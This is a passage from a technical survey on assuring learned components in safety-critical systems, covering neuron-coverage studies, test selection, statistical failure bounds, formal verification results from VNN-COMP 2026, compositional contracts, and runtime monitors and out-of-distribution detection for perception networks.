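Larger test sets usually have higher coverage, which weakens the early evidence that coverage responds to errors. That evidence came from adding adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model err, to a set of ordinary tests and finding that coverage rose. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) started with 5,000 ordinary images, which gave a coverage of 58.5% on one of the finer measures. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

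Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size. For each of nine combinations of model and dataset, they created hundreds of sets with different mixtures of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and checked whether the sets with higher coverage also revealed more errors. Sets with higher neuron coverage, or higher coverage on related measures, generally did not reveal more errors. A measure of how much the network's activity differs from its activity on the training data did better, correlating at least moderately with the number of errors revealed in more than half of the nine cases.

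In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified two standard methods for generating adversarial examples so that the examples also activated more neurons, which raises coverage. They produced 2,095 test suites for eight models. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of successful attacks, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

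Results for language models are similar. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made altered copies, some harmless and some that caused errors. In one example, the model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" left its answer correct, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed it. Adding error-causing copies raised some coverage measures substantially, in one case from 45% to over 60%, but adding harmless copies raised coverage almost as much. On average, the error-causing copies added only 0.32% more. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the number of error-causing texts by less than 5%. The largest model in the study had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

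A defender of coverage can reply that these studies test the wrong thing. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage and the power to reveal faults are different properties even in ordinary software, where a single test that triggers a bug covers very little code. On this view, coverage should show what the tests have left out. Ren and colleagues found some support for this use, since coverage was higher in 30 of 33 configurations when the tests were spread more evenly over the categories. But a tester can usually count the categories directly, which is much easier.

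Kim and colleagues also object that most of this research counts adversarial examples as faults. Developers use the term more broadly, to include mistakes in the training code and badly chosen settings, and no comprehensive benchmark of such real faults exists. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) came closer to real faults by grouping similar errors and counting each group as one fault, and also concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of how many faults a test set finds. The evidence against neuron coverage is consistent, but almost all of it comes from studies that used substitutes for real faults.

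### Measures in use in 2025 and 2026

New coverage measures have kept appearing despite these results. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many, and Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, combine the main types of test-adequacy measure in one tool:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| neuron coverage | the share of neurons that at least one test activates |
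| k-multisection coverage | the share of each neuron's usual output range, cut into k sections, that the tests reach |
| surprise adequacy | how far the network's activity on a test differs from its activity on training data |
| input distribution coverage | how many combinations of features the tests contain, according to a separately trained model |
| decision boundary coverage | how well the tests cover inputs near the point where the model's answer changes |
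| mutation score | the share of deliberately damaged copies of the model that the tests distinguish from the original |

The mutation score relates most directly to faults, because testers deliberately add faults to the model. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a standard set of 10,000 test images exposed only 44 of 101 damaged models, although some of the other 57 may have behaved almost like the original. The method takes a lot of computation because it may require training many models, and its value depends on whether the added faults resemble mistakes that people make.

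A more elaborate measure is not necessarily more reliable. Kim and colleagues examined a leading measure from 2023, which uses the spread of the neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. Its value could differ by up to 10.4% when they ran the same tests in a different order. It also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 ways of choosing which inputs people should label. They allowed between 50 and 200 inputs, or 125 on average, and asked how many errors the chosen inputs revealed and how well they predicted the model's accuracy on the full dataset. The table shows averages for four of the methods:

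| Method | Errors found, classification | Accuracy estimate off by | Errors found, steering | Accuracy estimate off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surprise (distance-based) | 105 | 73 points | not applicable | not applicable |
| model's own uncertainty | 59 | 36 points | not applicable | not applicable |
| random sampling | 16 | 2 points | 38 | 2 points |
| neuron coverage | 9 | 14 points | 66 | 20 points |

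Neuron coverage found fewer errors than random sampling in classification, but more than any other method in predicting steering angles. The steering result is the best recent evidence in favour of neuron coverage, although all the steering tests used variants of one driving dataset.

The table also shows why one test set cannot serve every purpose. The surprise measure picks inputs that the model gets wrong, so accuracy on those inputs is far lower than the model's overall accuracy. Random sampling finds few errors but gives a good estimate of how common they are. The methods designed to estimate accuracy did no better than random sampling on classification.

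The number of errors can also exaggerate how many separate faults a method has found. The 105 errors fell into about ten groups of similar inputs. To check that the groups represented different faults, Zhang and colleagues retrained models on most of one group at a time. For steering, this improved accuracy by 87% on the rest of that group and by 19% on the other groups.

In practice, the choice may depend on what a team can get to work. Kao and colleagues cite interviews in which industrial developers said the existing tools were hard to use. Some tools need the training data, some need an extra model, and some have no public code.

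### What a series of passed tests shows

Suppose a component passes n independent tests drawn at random from the conditions of real use. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of passing all of them is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 passed tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%, since a component with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

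The same calculation applies to hours of operation. To support a claim of at most one failure per million hours, a team needs about three million hours without a failure. Driving day and night, one car would take about 342 years to reach that total, and 100 cars would take about three and a half years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The bound relies on several conditions:

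- **The tests must match real use.** Three million hours on dry motorways do not bound the failure rate in snow.
- **They must be independent.** A thousand consecutive frames from one video are closer to a single test than to a thousand.
- **The component must stay the same.** Hours driven with last month's network count for that network only.
- **The oracle must catch the failures.** If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

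Tests chosen by a search do not satisfy the first condition, so the formula does not apply to them. Finding no failure in 10,000 runs of a search may be good news, but it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate without further assumptions.

### Fewer runs through importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use. To correct for this, it weights each failure by the probability of its conditions in real use divided by their probability in the tests.

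Suppose one drive in 10,000 includes an icy bend, and the car fails on one in 100 of those drives and never otherwise. The true failure rate is one per million drives. If a team puts an icy bend in half of 10,000 simulated drives, it can expect about 50 failures. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of icy bends divided by their simulated frequency, 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one per million. Random sampling would need about 50 million drives to produce as many failures.

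The saving depends on knowing how common icy bends are. If they occur on one drive in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The simulator must also reproduce how the car behaves on ice.

The method also assumes that the team has identified the dangerous conditions. In this example, the other 5,000 drives had no icy bend and no failure. By the 3/n rule, they show only that the failure rate on ordinary drives is below 0.06%, a bound 600 times the estimated total of one failure per million drives. The team can report that total only if it has other reason to believe that ordinary drives are safe.

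### A good score and a safe system

Developers often cite a component's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with known answers, as evidence that the component is safe. A low score can rule a component out, since a detector that misses a third of all pedestrians is unfit for a car. But a high score is much weaker evidence of safety, in part because it applies only to data similar to the benchmark. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one detector of malicious Android apps was 99.2% accurate on apps from its original source. When half of the test apps came from a different collection, its accuracy fell to 84.5%, which implies about 70% on the new half.

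A low average error can also hide serious mistakes. The three steering networks that Pei and colleagues tested all scored above 99.9% on a measure based on the average squared error, yet their tool found images on which such networks steered the wrong way. Most recorded driving is nearly straight, so a network can have a low average error and still fail on bends.

In a recent medical case, too, a model's score was not a reliable guide to the safety of the device that uses it. Zheng and colleagues summarise a talk by Tevfik Bultan on visual prostheses, implants that stimulate nerve cells to produce a form of artificial sight. Developers normally judge the model that controls the stimulation by its average error on data held back from training. Bultan's group instead searched for inputs that led to safety violations, and found this effective enough to propose it as an alternative way to evaluate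 such models. They also analysed image classifiers for medical diagnosis and found that a model's accuracy or robustness does not always match its risk. The summary gives no figures, so the size of the mismatch is unclear.

A more accurate component can make a system less safe. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians each appear in 100 video frames. Detector A misses every pedestrian in one frame, so it is right in 99% of cases. Detector B misses five pedestrians in every frame and never misses the others, so it is right in 99.5%. If the car's software can keep track of a pedestrian through one missed frame, the car with detector A notices everyone, while the car with detector B may hit five people. Counting the pedestrians that a detector misses for ten frames in a row would rank the two correctly, but an engineer can choose that measure only after working out how the rest of the car uses the detector's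 output.

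## Proving properties of a neural network

Proving a property of a neural network always means showing that every input in a chosen region leads to an output in a permitted set, whereas a test shows what the network does on only one input.

The standard property to prove is local robustness. A network is locally robust at a photo it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every image whose colour values each differ from the photo's by at most a small amount ε. Testing cannot prove this because there are too many such images to check. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each can move up or down by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, there are up to 5^3,072 possible images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

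Local robustness covers only images similar to one photo, and it does not show that the label is right. For example, a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is locally robust around every photo.

### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input x and two neurons. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property to prove is that y is at most 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

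Interval arithmetic works out the possible range of each quantity in turn. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron gives a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This range does not prove the property. The true maximum is 1, but the calculation treats the neurons as independent and so allows both to reach 1 at once.

Splitting on the sign of x solves the problem:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron gives 0, so y is at most 1.
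- If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron gives 0, so y is again at most 1.

Verification tools do the same on a larger scale. Bound propagation carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. The resulting range may be wider than the true one but never narrower, which *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) calls an over-approximation. A range that satisfies the property therefore proves it, while a range that does not satisfy it settles nothing. Branch and bound then adds the splitting:

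1. Compute bounds for the region. If they satisfy the property, this region is finished.
2. If they do not, search the region for an input that breaks the property. If the property were "y is at most 0.8", x = 1 would be such a counterexample.
3. If the search finds nothing, split the region in two, or consider separately the cases where some neuron's input is positive and where it is negative. Then repeat the steps for each part.

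If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The output y is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2, which equals 1 because the x terms cancel. This proves the property without any split. Some tools use zonotopes for a similar purpose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited amount along each of several fixed directions. If two neurons depend on the same direction, their movements along it can cancel too.

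### Why the exact problem is hard

In each half of the example, the network was a straight line. More generally, a ReLU network computes a linear function for any fixed set of neurons that receive a positive input, which makes the property easy to check for that set. The difficulty is the number of possible sets. ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises drones how to turn to avoid a collision, uses networks with 300 neurons, which allows up to 2^300 (about 10^90) sets.

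Branch and bound usually has to examine only a tiny fraction of these, but no known method avoids the explosion in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. The proof relies on the fact that a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, two kinds of neuron are enough:

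- ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. For "not b", the neuron uses 1 − b in place of b.
- a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 if a is exactly 0 or 1, and positive if a lies in between.

The network adds up the first kind in one output and the second kind in another. Some input between 0 and 1 makes both outputs 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly decide whether such an input exists for any network could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

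### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample within a time limit, which was about two minutes for ACAS Xu. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the problem sets.

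| Network and property | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: turn advice meets safety rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| sentence filter: same label for all paraphrases | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| power grid: predicted settings respect physical limits | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| large image classifier (VGGNet-16): local robustness | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
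| smaller image classifiers (CIFAR-100): local robustness | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| traffic sign classifiers: local robustness | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| vision transformers: local robustness | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The tool solved every problem for the largest network, where some regions allowed only a single pixel to change, but left 77 of 200 problems unsolved for transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

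The overall share of 94% depends on which problems people submitted. Some proposers removed easy problems, and others chose networks that suit the tools. One set used image classifiers trained in a way that made them easier to verify, but α,β-CROWN still solved only 38 of its 60 problems, which the proposer had selected to include hard ones. This kind of training also limits accuracy. When each colour value could change by two steps out of 255, one of these networks labelled 84% of test images correctly, and the tool could prove 66% both correct and robust. For changes of eight steps, the figures for a network of the same design were 57% and 35%.

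SuperSimple, a much simpler entry, gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far below the winner's total, but only 544 proofs.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, although a wrong answer lost a tool 15 times as many points as a correct one earned. Agate gave 955 wrong answers, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and the other five gave between 1 and 14 each. The winning tool gave only one, on a set of problems with deliberately well-hidden counterexamples.

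These totals include invalid counterexamples, which do little harm because anyone can check them by running the network. False proofs are more serious, and the competition detects one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the totals may be too low. For instance, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. False proofs in this set are unlikely to be detected because the proposers had already removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

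Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round at each step. A network can therefore violate a property that has been proved for it when its output is close to the limit the property sets.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its users must trust code that a language model wrote, just as users of the other tools must trust code that people wrote. As a longer-term remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest requiring each tool to output a proof that other software can check. Users could then rely on the proof without having to trust the tool that produced it.

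### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, but they are far larger than the ones in the competition, and their inputs are harder to describe. A text is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^47 possible strings of ten tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every string, so practical proofs need an input set with some structure.

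One such set is a region around the vectors that represent a sentence's tokens inside the model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, used these regions on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 inputs, they certified that the same next token, out of all 50,000 candidates, scored highest throughout the region. Replacing a token with its nearest neighbour would move a vector about 14 times as far as the regions extended, so no region contained a second sentence. The result is also weaker than a strict proof because the calculation uses an error term that they estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety, although a search for counterexamples found none.

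Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a more useful region, one that covers a sentence and its variants with synonyms. When verifiers propagate such a region through a whole language model, the bounds still become too wide. Ladner and Althoff therefore verify one layer at a time, bounding how far the layer can differ from a simpler network that researchers use to interpret it. They propose to combine the results for separate layers by showing that everything one block of the model can output lies inside the region verified for the next block. At one layer of GPT-2, the verified region is still about five times too small.

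Even with better tools, a proof may be impossible because the property is false. For example, Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases.

Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard tools need the network's weights and the bounds to fit on one processor, and they adapt methods from model training to spread both over several. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies only the few connections that close quotation marks in a modified model of GPT-2's size, on 1,280 prompts.

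As of late 2026, these methods can prove properties of small vision transformers, single layers and small circuits, but they have not proved a property of a complete large language model over a useful range of different sentences.

### A network inside a control loop

A controller's output changes its next input, so small errors can build up. Verifiers therefore compute reachable sets, which contain every state the system could be in after one step, two steps and so on.

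Suppose a network steers a car, and d is the car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, with negative values on the left. In each step the car moves sideways by the network's output u, so the new distance is d + u. The car starts with d between −1 and 1, and bound propagation shows that u is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two ranges gives a new distance between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows because the calculation does not account for the network steering left when the car is on the right.

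The result improves if the verifier proves how u depends on d. Suppose it shows that u is always within 0.1 of −0.5 × d. The new distance is then within 0.1 of 0.5 × d, so it lies between −0.6 and 0.6. That is inside the starting range, so analysing one step is enough to prove that the car stays within a metre of the centre however long it drives.

The competition included both kinds of proof. In one set of problems, entrants had to determine whether a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway stays close to a simple linear formula. The winner proved that it does in 59 of 60 cases and found a violation in the other. In another set of problems, entrants had to determine whether controllers with two to six state variables keep the system inside a safe set. The winner proved this in six cases and found violations in the other six.

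These proofs also depend on a correct description of how the machine moves. In a third set, a small neural network trained to imitate a quadcopter replaced the quadcopter. The winner's 68 proofs of stability apply to that network, and engineers must show separately how closely it matches the real machine.

### Dividing the proof between components

A car is too complex to verify as a whole. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives each component a contract, which states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about the rest of the system. If every component meets its contract and the contracts together imply a rule for the whole system, the system obeys that rule.

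In their example, a car must stop within three seconds if the traffic light is red. They divide this into two contracts:

- If the network reports "red", the brakes stop the car within three seconds.
- If the light is red, the network reports "red".

The first contract concerns ordinary software and mechanics, so standard model checkers can handle it. It also shows what the rest of the system must assume about the network. Suppose the brakes need only 2.2 seconds, the camera takes ten images per second, and the car keeps braking after a single report. The network then has 0.8 seconds to spare, so it only has to recognise the light once in the first eight images, which is a much weaker requirement than being right about every image. Finding suitable assumptions is often difficult manual work, although Păsăreanu and colleagues mention algorithms that can learn them for some kinds of system.

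The second contract is harder because it refers to a real traffic light. Păsăreanu and colleagues replace it with many local statements. An algorithm groups nearby training inputs that share a label, and a solver tries to prove that the network gives that label throughout the region around each group. They tested this method on ACAS Xu with about 2.7 million inputs whose correct advice was known. The solver proved 125 regions free of wrong advice. In 52 more, it ruled out particular kinds of wrong advice, which can be enough if only some mistakes are dangerous.

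ACAS Xu has just five numerical inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. For a car's network that takes camera images, the input regions covered by the proofs would be a tiny part of what the car might see. The car would need a monitor to detect images outside those regions, and if the network changed in service, it would need new proofs.

### What counts as a pedestrian?

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof needs a precise definition of the right answer. For ACAS Xu, engineers can state which advice is correct for given positions and speeds, but pedestrian detection has no such definition in terms of pixels. Local robustness avoids the problem by comparing the network's answers with one another. A competition problem on object detection does the same, since it requires only that the network still find the same object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN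 proved this in 66 of 72 cases, but such proofs do not show whether the network missed a pedestrian in the original image.

One response is to put the specification at the interface, as in the first braking contract, which starts from the network's output and so needs no definition of a red light in pixels. The proof is exact, but it doesn't establish that the output is correct. If the network outputs "green" at a red light, the car can drive on without breaking the contract. The regions of Păsăreanu and colleagues partly address this gap, but they assume that every image near a group of red-light images also shows a red light.

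A second approach defines the images by how they are produced. In the taxiing problem, another neural network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other conditions. The property can then refer to the position instead of the pixels. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, not every image from a real camera, so it does not cover wet taxiways if the generator never draws puddles.

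Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that an absolute guarantee is infeasible in an open environment and propose a statistical one. Their method has two steps. Engineers first analyse the whole system, for example in simulation, to find out how component failures affect it. They then examine the learned component itself and aim for a guarantee of the form

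P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

This means that, with confidence above 1 − δ, the component's error rate in use is at most ε. The earlier bound from 1,000 passed tests has the same form, with ε = 0.3% and δ = 5%, and depends on the same conditions. People or other sensors still have to check which answers were right, but they can do this case by case, without a general formula.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a network alone can be reliable enough, so they pair it with a monitor. The monitor groups similar recorded cases into boxes and accepts a new decision only if it falls into a box of correct ones. Both the error rate inside a box and the share of new inputs that fall into any box matter, because a monitor that rejects everything would be safe but useless. Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error rate. With n independent cases, the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than ε with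 probability at most e^(−2nε²). Keeping that probability to at most 5% for ε = 1% requires about 15,000 labelled cases in each box. Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula that combines the two quantities to future work.

A statistical guarantee does not provide certainty about any particular case. A detector guaranteed to miss at most 0.1% of pedestrians could still miss 10,000 in ten million encounters.

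Bensalem and colleagues consider a network's overall error rate sufficient for an argument about the whole system only if the network's failures are unrelated to those of other components. Failures may be related, for example when heavy rain affects both a camera and a radar. In that case, the argument needs a guarantee for each particular input, which is harder to obtain.

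## Detecting when a learned component is unreliable in use

Test results and proofs describe how a network performs on average or within particular regions. They do not show whether a car's pedestrian detector is right about the image the camera has just taken. That image has no label to check the network's answer against, and the car needs the network because it has no other reliable way to find every pedestrian.

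A monitor has to rely on signs of error that it can measure without having the right answer. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, calls these signs surrogates. The main ones are inputs unlike the training data, unusual activity inside the network, and conditions that break an assumption of an earlier proof.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to recognise inputs from a different distribution than the training data. A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Developers often choose the threshold so that 5% of inputs from the training distribution raise a false alarm, for example with the ranking method of conformal prediction.

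The simplest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier's last step, softmax, turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the result is 0.97 for "truck" and 0.03 for "car", the confidence is 0.97. But these numbers only compare the labels the network knows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network trained on cars and trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck, because the features that separate trucks from cars may match the dog.

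Other detectors measure how far the network's internal activations for a new input are from those for the training data. This works only if the network has learned features that set the new input apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The distance score ranked a random dog image as more unusual than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it had not learned features that separate them.

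### Unusual activations and the box method

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, describe a monitor that records the range of values each neuron takes:

1. Run the trained network on its training data and record the activations of one layer near the output. Keep only the inputs that the network classified correctly.
2. Sort the recorded activations by class, and group similar ones within each class into clusters.
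3. For each cluster, note the smallest and largest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.
4. In use, let the network classify the new input and record the same layer. Accept the answer if the activations fall inside a box of the predicted class, and raise an alarm otherwise.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, work through an example with two neurons. The network classified four training inputs correctly as class 1:

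| Training input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| B | 0.222 | 0.162 |
| C | 0.690 | 0.610 |
| D | 0.790 | 0.710 |

A single box around all four points spans 0.078 to 0.79 for neuron 1 and 0.062 to 0.71 for neuron 2. Two smaller boxes, one around A and B and one around C and D, leave out the empty space between them. Suppose a new input produces the activations (0.58, 0.56) and the network again predicts class 1. A monitor with the single box accepts the prediction because the box contains this point, but a monitor with the two smaller boxes raises an alarm because neither contains it.

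The empty space matters in this example because the network put two inputs of class 2 into class 1 during training, and their activations, (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381), lie inside the large box. Wu and colleagues therefore also build boxes around known mistakes. Their monitor accepts an answer if the activations fall only in a box of correct answers, outputs "uncertain" if they fall in both kinds of box, and otherwise rejects the answer.

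Small boxes reduce missed alarms but increase false ones. With one box per training input, the monitor would reject almost everything new. Developers can compensate by widening the boxes slightly. The box around C and D would have to be 1.2 times as wide to admit a near miss such as (0.80, 0.70), but 3.2 times as wide to admit (0.58, 0.56). When Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on five handwritten digits and tested it on all ten, widening the boxes by 9% was enough to remove every false alarm. However, they chose this figure using the test images, and a developer would have to choose it in advance.

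The monitor never rejects an input used to build its boxes. Henzinger and colleagues also show that false alarms disappear once the boxes cover every activation that the known classes can produce, but developers cannot confirm that the boxes do so. On a set of traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, the boxes were still far from full coverage. Checking an image takes less than a millisecond on a laptop.

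No amount of training data rules out missed alarms, because an unfamiliar input can produce activations inside a box. To address this, Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that measures the error rate within each box.

### Broken assumptions of a proof

A proof about a network holds only under the proof's assumptions, and a monitor can check some of these while the system runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose guards that check whether each input falls in a region where a solver has proved the network's answer, and trigger a fail-safe action if it does not.

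One of their regions for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu has its centre at (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33). The five numbers are scaled values for the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. If an input's differences from the centre add up to at most 0.28, the network is certain to output "clear of conflict", which is the right advice there. For the input (0.25, 0.35, 0.30, 0.30, 0.38), the differences are 0.06, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, which add up to 0.20, so the proof applies. For (0.30, 0.31, 0.40, 0.40, 0.33), they add up to 0.30, so the input is outside this region, and the guard raises an alarm unless another proved region contains it.

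This guard gives a much stronger assurance than a box of activations. Inside a proved region, the network's answer is proved correct, as long as the solver is right and the sensors are accurate. Its alarms are weaker evidence of error, because the network may also give good advice outside the proved regions. If those regions cover only a small part of normal flight, most alarms will be false.

Other assumptions are about the rest of the system. The earlier proof about lane keeping assumed that a car at distance d from the centre moves to d + u after a steering output of u. If the car is at 0.8 metres and the output is −0.4, the car should move to 0.4 metres. If the next measurement is 0.7, perhaps because of a strong crosswind, the assumption has failed, and a monitor can report this while the car is still safely in its lane.

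### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An OOD detector looks for unfamiliar inputs, but the car needs to know about wrong answers. All four combinations can occur:

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | detects a pedestrian on a dry street | misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car, although the training data contain many such scenes |
| **Unfamiliar input** | detects a pedestrian in snow, although it trained only on summer scenes | takes an overturned lorry for open road |

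A perfect OOD detector would raise a false alarm about the pedestrian in snow and miss the error about the half-hidden pedestrian. Testing can hide this problem. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest testing a monitor by artificially altering images and checking whether it flags them as unfamiliar. This is much easier than testing the network on every plausible input, but a monitor can pass this test without detecting any errors on familiar images.

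A network's confidence is also a poor measure of how unfamiliar an input is. Many photos in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, show several objects, so a network is rightly unsure which label to choose. Li, Lu and colleagues found that confidence-based scores could barely distinguish these familiar photos from unfamiliar ones. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images, the scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 image classifiers. For a language model that classified familiar sentence pairs with 96% accuracy, they missed more than 90% of the pairs from two unfamiliar collections.

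In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested how well out-of-distribution (OOD) scores identify answers that should not be trusted. They mixed ordinary ImageNet test images with unfamiliar ones, and counted an accepted answer as a failure if it was wrong or if the image was unfamiliar. The table shows the share of failures among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of strictness in accepting answers. "Near" images resemble the training classes and "far" ones are plainly different. The columns contain different image collections, so results can be compared only within a column.

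| Score used to accept answers | Failures, near | Failures, far |
|---|---|---|
| confidence | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| distance from training activations | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| Gram (correlations between activations) | 48.8% | 42.5% |
| confidence and distance together | 22.6% | 7.7% |

Plain confidence did better than most of the specialised scores, and one of them, Gram, did far worse. Adding the distance score to confidence reduced failures by about a fifth for far images but only by about 6% for near ones. These gains are a best case, because the best pair of thresholds at each level was chosen with the answers known. In a smaller experiment, thresholds tuned on one kind of unfamiliar image and used on another scored 26.0 out of 100, compared with 31.9 for the best possible thresholds and 24.4 for confidence alone, tuned in the same way.

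Training that improves a network's detection of unfamiliar images can make it less reliable in other ways. Li, Sha and colleagues found this with CutMix, a training method that pastes parts of images into each other. It improved detection of unfamiliar images but made the network's confidence less useful for predicting its errors on familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar conflict with outlier exposure, which trains a network to have low confidence on a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection on most of their tests, but accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images fell by over 10%. In snow, a car would usually be better off with a network that still recognises pedestrians than with one that only detects that the snow is unfamiliar.

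### When detection cannot be learned

Some of these failures do not depend on the method. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies a learner that sees only familiar inputs in training and must then separate them from unfamiliar ones. It proves that no learner can always succeed, even if the two groups never overlap and the learner can take any finite number of examples. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar. Learning a specification from logs of normal runs has the same difficulty, and *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) treats OOD detection as a case of learning from positive examples alone.

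A detector can succeed if there is a known gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the training data contain speeds of 40, 50 and 60 km/h, and every unfamiliar speed differs from every familiar one by more than 7 km/h. The detector can then accept any speed within 7 km/h of one it has seen, such as 55 km/h, without ever accepting an unfamiliar one. Its false alarms gradually disappear as the training data grow. If the familiar inputs also lie within a limited range, Garov and Chaudhuri can say in advance how many examples are enough.

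That number can be enormous, because the examples have to cover every combination of features. Ten features with ten distinguishable levels each give ten billion combinations. For street scenes, nobody knows whether the gap exists or how large it is. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have convenient properties such as this gap.

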